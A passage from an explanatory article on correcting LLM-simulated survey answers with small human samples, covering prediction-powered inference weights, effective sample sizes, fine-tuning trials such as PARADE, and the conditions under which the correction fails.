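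The 53% may be a worse estimate than the 51% it replaces. The following counts fit the percentages in the example:

| | Simulated yes | Simulated no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real yes | 71 | 31 | 102 |
| Real no | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The correlation between real and simulated answers here is 0.20, about what Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins. The variance of the rectified estimate is

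Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − ŷ)/n.

The difference y − ŷ is 1 for 31 people, −1 for 49 and 0 for the other 120, so its variance is 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the real answers alone. The margin of error is therefore larger for the rectified estimate (8.8 points) than for the plain average of the 200 real answers (6.9 points).

In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic solve this problem by giving the simulation an adjustable weight, λ:

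estimate = real average + λ × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the n people).

A weight of 1 gives the 53% above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. If the simulated sample is very large, the variance is

[σ² − 2λ Cov(y, ŷ) + λ² Var(ŷ)]/n,

where σ² is the variance of the real answers. This is smallest at λ = Cov(y, ŷ)/Var(ŷ), the slope of a regression of real answers on simulated ones. Putting that value back into the formula gives

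(1 − r²)σ²/n,

where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers. In the example the best weight is about 0.2, so the estimate becomes 51.4% and its margin of error 6.8 points.

Dividing n by 1 − r² gives the effective sample size, the number of real people who would give the same precision without a simulation. With full weight, and equal variance in the real and simulated answers, the variance is 2(1 − r)σ²/n instead. The table gives the value of 200 real people in both cases:

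| Correlation r | Best weight | Full weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.4 | 238 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.6 | 312 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 556 | 500 |

At a correlation of 0.2, giving the simulated answers the best weight adds the equivalent of eight respondents, who would cost about $90 at Pew's rate. Giving the simulated answers full weight loses the equivalent of 75 respondents. Full weight helps only if the correlation is more than half the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the real one. The correlation must therefore exceed 0.5 if the two spreads are equal, or 0.25 if the simulated answers have half the spread of the human ones.

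Most simulations are in the upper rows of the table. The highest correlation in the Eurobarometer test was 0.40. Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins reached 0.59, but on questions from the same panel study that supplied their data. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) states the same rule in terms of the number of people a study needs, which falls by a fraction of about r². A model that explains half the variation in people's answers halves the human sample, and one with a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by 4%.

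These figures assume an unlimited simulated sample. With N simulated respondents and n real ones, r² is multiplied by N/(N + n). With 5,000 simulated respondents and a correlation of 0.6, 200 real people give the precision of 306 instead of 312, so there is little point in simulating more.

Accuracy is a poor guide to the size of the gain, so *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes a separate measure, the variance that remains after correction. If a simulation places every person exactly two points below their real answer on a seven-point scale, it is very inaccurate, but a single real answer is enough to correct it. A simulation that gives everyone the true national average needs no correction on average, but it cannot show whether a sample is unusual, so it adds no precision to the human data. A good match with the national distribution,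 which most sellers advertise, therefore doesn't show how much a simulation would help here. The team needs r, which it can only get by simulating the same people it has interviewed.

The paper uses the measure to divide human interviews among questions when each person answers only some of them. The usual rule gives each question a share proportional to the square root of its remaining variance. For two evenly split questions with correlations of 0.2 and 0.6, it assigns 220 and 180 of 400 interviews. The total variance is only 1% lower than with 200 each, so the split matters only when questions differ much more than this.

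### Gains in practice

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the method to experiments. In a mixed-subjects design, people provide the reference answers, and the model's predictions count as extra observations that may or may not be informative. The paper also works out how to divide a budget between human participants and model predictions. According to Hullman and colleagues, its main result was that adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. That implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions.

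A 13% gain can be worth paying for when the survey is large. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, a software guide by van Loon and Kanopka (2026), uses example prices of $5 per human answer and one cent per prediction. At those prices, the extra 1,275 people would have cost $6,375 and the 100,000 predictions about $1,000. In a survey of 200 people, the same percentage gain would save about $130.

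For a budget of $5,000 at these prices, the guide's planning tool recommends 970 people plus predictions for 7,500 others, with an expected precision equal to that of about 1,900 people. But van Loon and Kanopka generated the example data themselves, with correlations between predictions and outcomes of about 0.64 and 0.77 in the two arms of the experiment. The formula above gives smaller gains for a simple average. The best split of $5,000 is as precise as about 1,460 interviews at a correlation of 0.6 and about 1,023 at 0.2, compared with 1,000 if the whole budget is spent on interviews.

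The most direct test on surveys is by Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They estimated the average calories Americans eat in a day, from a national health survey of about 8,500 people, and the average answers to two Pew questions, on living standards and on the Supreme Court, from fewer than 700 people each. They simulated answers with four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, and corrected the estimates using answers from 100 real people. The error in the table is the distance from the true average as a percentage of that average, averaged over the three questions.

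| Source of the simulated answers | Error, no correction | Error, full weight | Error, best weight | 100 people are worth, full weight | 100 people are worth, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics in the prompt | 56% | 11% | 4.3% | 68 | 104 |
| Persona based on past answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% | 64 | 107 |
| Model trained on earlier waves | 35% | 7% | 2.8% | 63 | 102 |
| Model trained on other Pew questions | 86% | 19% | 3.5% | 57 | 101 |

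The fall from 56% to 4.3% came mostly from the human answers, as the last column shows. The best weights on the simulation averaged 0.15 for calories, 0.30 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the 100 people, which would have been nearly as accurate on its own. Giving the simulation full weight always reduced precision.

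The largest gain was 14%, for calories, when the personas drew on what each person had reported eating on an earlier day. That gain implies a correlation of about 0.35. Every method's gain shrank when Krsteski and colleagues increased the human sample from 50 to 200.

In the talk *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, Gligorić, a member of the same team, illustrates why the correlation stays low. Even white women aged 66 to 70 who weigh 60 to 70 kilograms and follow no special diet reported eating anywhere from about 500 to 2,500 calories in a day.

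### What a simulation is worth without new interviews

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, show how a team with no human answers to its question can still put a realistic margin of error on its simulation, using older questions that people have answered.

Suppose true support is 40% but the model would say yes 60% of the time. The usual margin of error for 10 simulated answers is 30 points, so a result of 60% still covers the truth. For 100 answers the margin is 9.6 points, and the interval from 50.4% to 69.6% misses it. Beyond about 23 answers, the simulation looks more precise than it is. Huang and colleagues find the largest safe number in four steps:

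1. Collect questions similar to the new one that real people have already answered.
2. Simulate many answers to each of them.
3. For 1, 2, 3 and more simulated answers per question, compute the interval and count how often it misses the human average.
4. Stop before the misses exceed 2.5% of the questions, and use that number of simulated answers for the new question.

The limit is 2.5% instead of the usual 5% because the human averages come from samples. When an interval misses the true average, the miss is certain to show only if the human sample's average falls on the far side of the true average from the interval, which happens about half the time.

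Huang and colleagues widen their intervals by a fixed factor and correct for this at the end, which turns the safe number into an estimate of how many real people the model is worth. They compare the model to a call centre staffed by that many people, where even ten thousand calls would only reveal what those people think. On 385 Pew opinion questions, GPT-4o did best of the eight models tested and was worth about 58 people. On 412 school maths questions, where the models answered as pupils, all eight were worth about 20 people or fewer. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, and far stronger ones have come out since.

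The estimate of 58 people is probably too high. Huang and colleagues used an interval that holds even for very few answers, and it is at least one and a half times as wide as the usual one. A wider interval tolerates larger errors, so with the usual one GPT-4o would have been equivalent to fewer than about 25 people. That is closer to the ten people Peng and colleagues estimated for their twins.

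The guarantee also holds only on average over questions like the older ones, so a company that sets the number using questions about politics has no guarantee for a question about toothpaste.

### Training the model on survey answers

Researchers can also use human data to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on survey questions paired with people's real answers. One round of fine-tuning might improve the model's answers to many later questions, whereas a correction applies to one question at a time.

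Krsteski and colleagues tested two versions. In one, the models learned from earlier waves of the same survey. In the other, they learned from SubPOP, a collection that Suh and colleagues released in 2025, with 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups. SubPOP training adjusts the probabilities a model gives to the answer options until they match each group's real percentages. The table gives the error before any correction:

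| Question | Demographics in the prompt | Trained on earlier waves | Trained on SubPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories per day | 88% | 7% | 181% |
| Living standards | 48% | 34% | 45% |
| Supreme Court | 31% | 63% | 33% |

Training on earlier waves worked very well for the calorie question, which an earlier wave had also asked. The two Pew questions were new, and the training helped with one but doubled the error on the other. SubPOP training made almost no difference on the Pew questions and made the calorie estimate worse. Its error of 181% is equivalent to people eating nearly 5,000 calories a day instead of 1,766. Suh and colleagues had found that their training carries over to new surveys and groups. Three questions are too few to overturn that finding, but they show that a buyer should not assume the training will carry over.

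Larger collections give more encouraging results. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a paper on training simulators from small pilot samples, summarises several of these results. Kolluri and colleagues trained two open models on about 2.9 million answers from over 400,000 participants in social science experiments. On experiments left out of training, the models' errors were 26% and 30% lower than GPT-4o's. Yong Cao and colleagues matched national answer distributions in the World Values Survey and Pew data, and their models also did better on new questions and countries. These are improvements over other simulations, so they do not show that the trained models beat a simple baseline or a small human sample.

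PARADE, a method from October 2026, handles new combinations of traits. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, train a small add-on to the model for each trait value, such as being a woman, belonging to an age group or living in a particular country. They first train a shared add-on on questions with random answers, so that it learns the answer format but no opinions. To simulate young women in one country, the program adds the shared add-on and the three trait add-ons to the model, then asks the question without a persona in the prompt. Two sexes, six age groups and 60 countries need 68 trait add-ons, compared with 720 if every combination had its own.

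The table gives results for Qwen3.5 9B, one of the three models tested, on the World Values Survey and a second collection, SocioBench. Distance means the Wasserstein distance from the real distribution of answers, so lower is better.

| Method | Exact matches, World Values Survey | Distance | Exact matches, SocioBench | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits in the prompt | 40.3% | 0.272 | 33.8% | 0.224 |
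| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 0.318 | 37.6% | 0.254 |
| PARADE | 48.9% | 0.176 | 38.8% | 0.167 |

Ordinary fine-tuning matched more individuals but moved the overall distribution further from the real one, a known effect of giving everyone the most likely answer. PARADE avoided this shift and also matched slightly more individuals. However, a rival method, SimVBG, matched the SocioBench distributions better on some measures.

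PARADE can simulate a group that was missing from the training data as long as each of the group's traits was present. For example, it could simulate elderly men in a country where the survey had reached only younger ones. It has no add-on for a country that was never in the data. The design also relies on the effects of separate traits roughly adding up. If a policy is popular only among young graduates, adding an effect for youth to an effect for a degree will describe their views badly.

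### Dividing the answers between training and correction

A team cannot use the same people's answers both to train the model and to correct it. Suppose it trains the model on the 200 people from the first example. The model may learn their answers so well that it simulates 52% yes for them, against a real 51%, but still simulates 62% yes for everyone else. The correction would then be one point instead of nine, and the team would report 61%.

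Krsteski and colleagues tried several ways to divide 1,000 answers on diet between training and correction. The error was smallest when 20% went to training. Using more for training increased the gain in precision from the simulation but also raised the error and the uncertainty. They recommend keeping most of the answers for the correction.

They give little attention to a third option, which is to average all 1,000 answers without the model. If a share s of n answers goes to training, the rest are as informative as answers from (1 − s)n/(1 − r²) people, where r is the trained model's correlation with individual answers. This exceeds n only if r² is greater than s. For a single question, training on 20% of the answers therefore helps only if r is above 0.45, and training on 80% requires an r above 0.89. In the main test, training on earlier food diaries gave a gain of about 3% on diet. With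 that gain, 800 people would count as about 820, so the plain average of 1,000 would be better. Training makes more sense when the team already has old answers or will use the model for many questions.

*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) derives a rule for the best way to divide the human sample between training and correction. It also changes the goal of training from making errors small to making them vary little between people, because the correction removes any error that is the same for everyone. The rule has been tried on wine reviews but not yet on surveys.

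### What breaks the correction

The 200 people must be a random sample of the population that the 5,000 personas represent. If they instead come from a volunteer panel whose members oppose the policy more than other people of the same age, sex and education, the simulation might be 9 points too high for the panel but only 4 points too high for the public. The team would then subtract 9 points and report 53%, when true support is 58%. Adding more simulated respondents would only make the wrong figure look more precise. The volunteer samples in Pew's benchmark study were off by 5.8 points on average, far more than the tenth of a point by which the simulation reduced the margin of error in the first example.

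Weighting the 200 people to the census helps to the extent that the traits used in the weights explain the difference. Hullman and colleagues also describe a method by Guerdan and colleagues for non-random samples, which combines weights with a model of people's answers. The method stays valid if either the weights or the model is right, but no formula can correct the estimate if both are wrong.

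The simulated answers for the 200 must also come from the same model version, prompt and kind of persona as the other 5,000. If the 200 get richer personas because the team interviewed them, the team will measure a different error from the one in the large simulation. The personas must describe the actual 200 people. Random personas with the same mix of traits are not linked to individual people's answers, so r is zero and full weight halves the value of the sample. Kim and Cho's correction of the Korean personas, which was less accurate than the human answers alone, fits this pattern.

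Small groups are harder to correct. If 200 people are split evenly among eight groups, each group has 25 people and a margin of error of about 20 points, with or without the simulation. The best weight is also uncertain because the team has to estimate it from the same 25 people. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the tuned correction then improves precision only if the correlation between simulated and human answers is high enough. For bell-shaped data, the standard formula puts the threshold at 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people. That is 0.07 for 200 people but 0.21 for 25, so a simulation with a correlation of 0.2 would slightly reduce the precision of the group estimates.

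Applying one national correction to every group removes only the error that the groups share. If the simulation is 14 points too low for men and 4 points too high for women, the national figure is 5 points too low. Adding 5 points to everyone leaves men 9 points too low and women 9 points too high. Krsteski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied a single correction to the diet survey. The error fell in six of seven groups (for men, from 13.9% to 8.7%) but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

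Every new question needs its own human answers. The correction changes only the estimate, not the 5,000 simulated answers, so a colleague who uses the same file to compare graduates with everyone else will get the uncorrected gap. The formula also works for that gap and for regression coefficients, but the team has to apply it to each figure separately and have enough real people for each.
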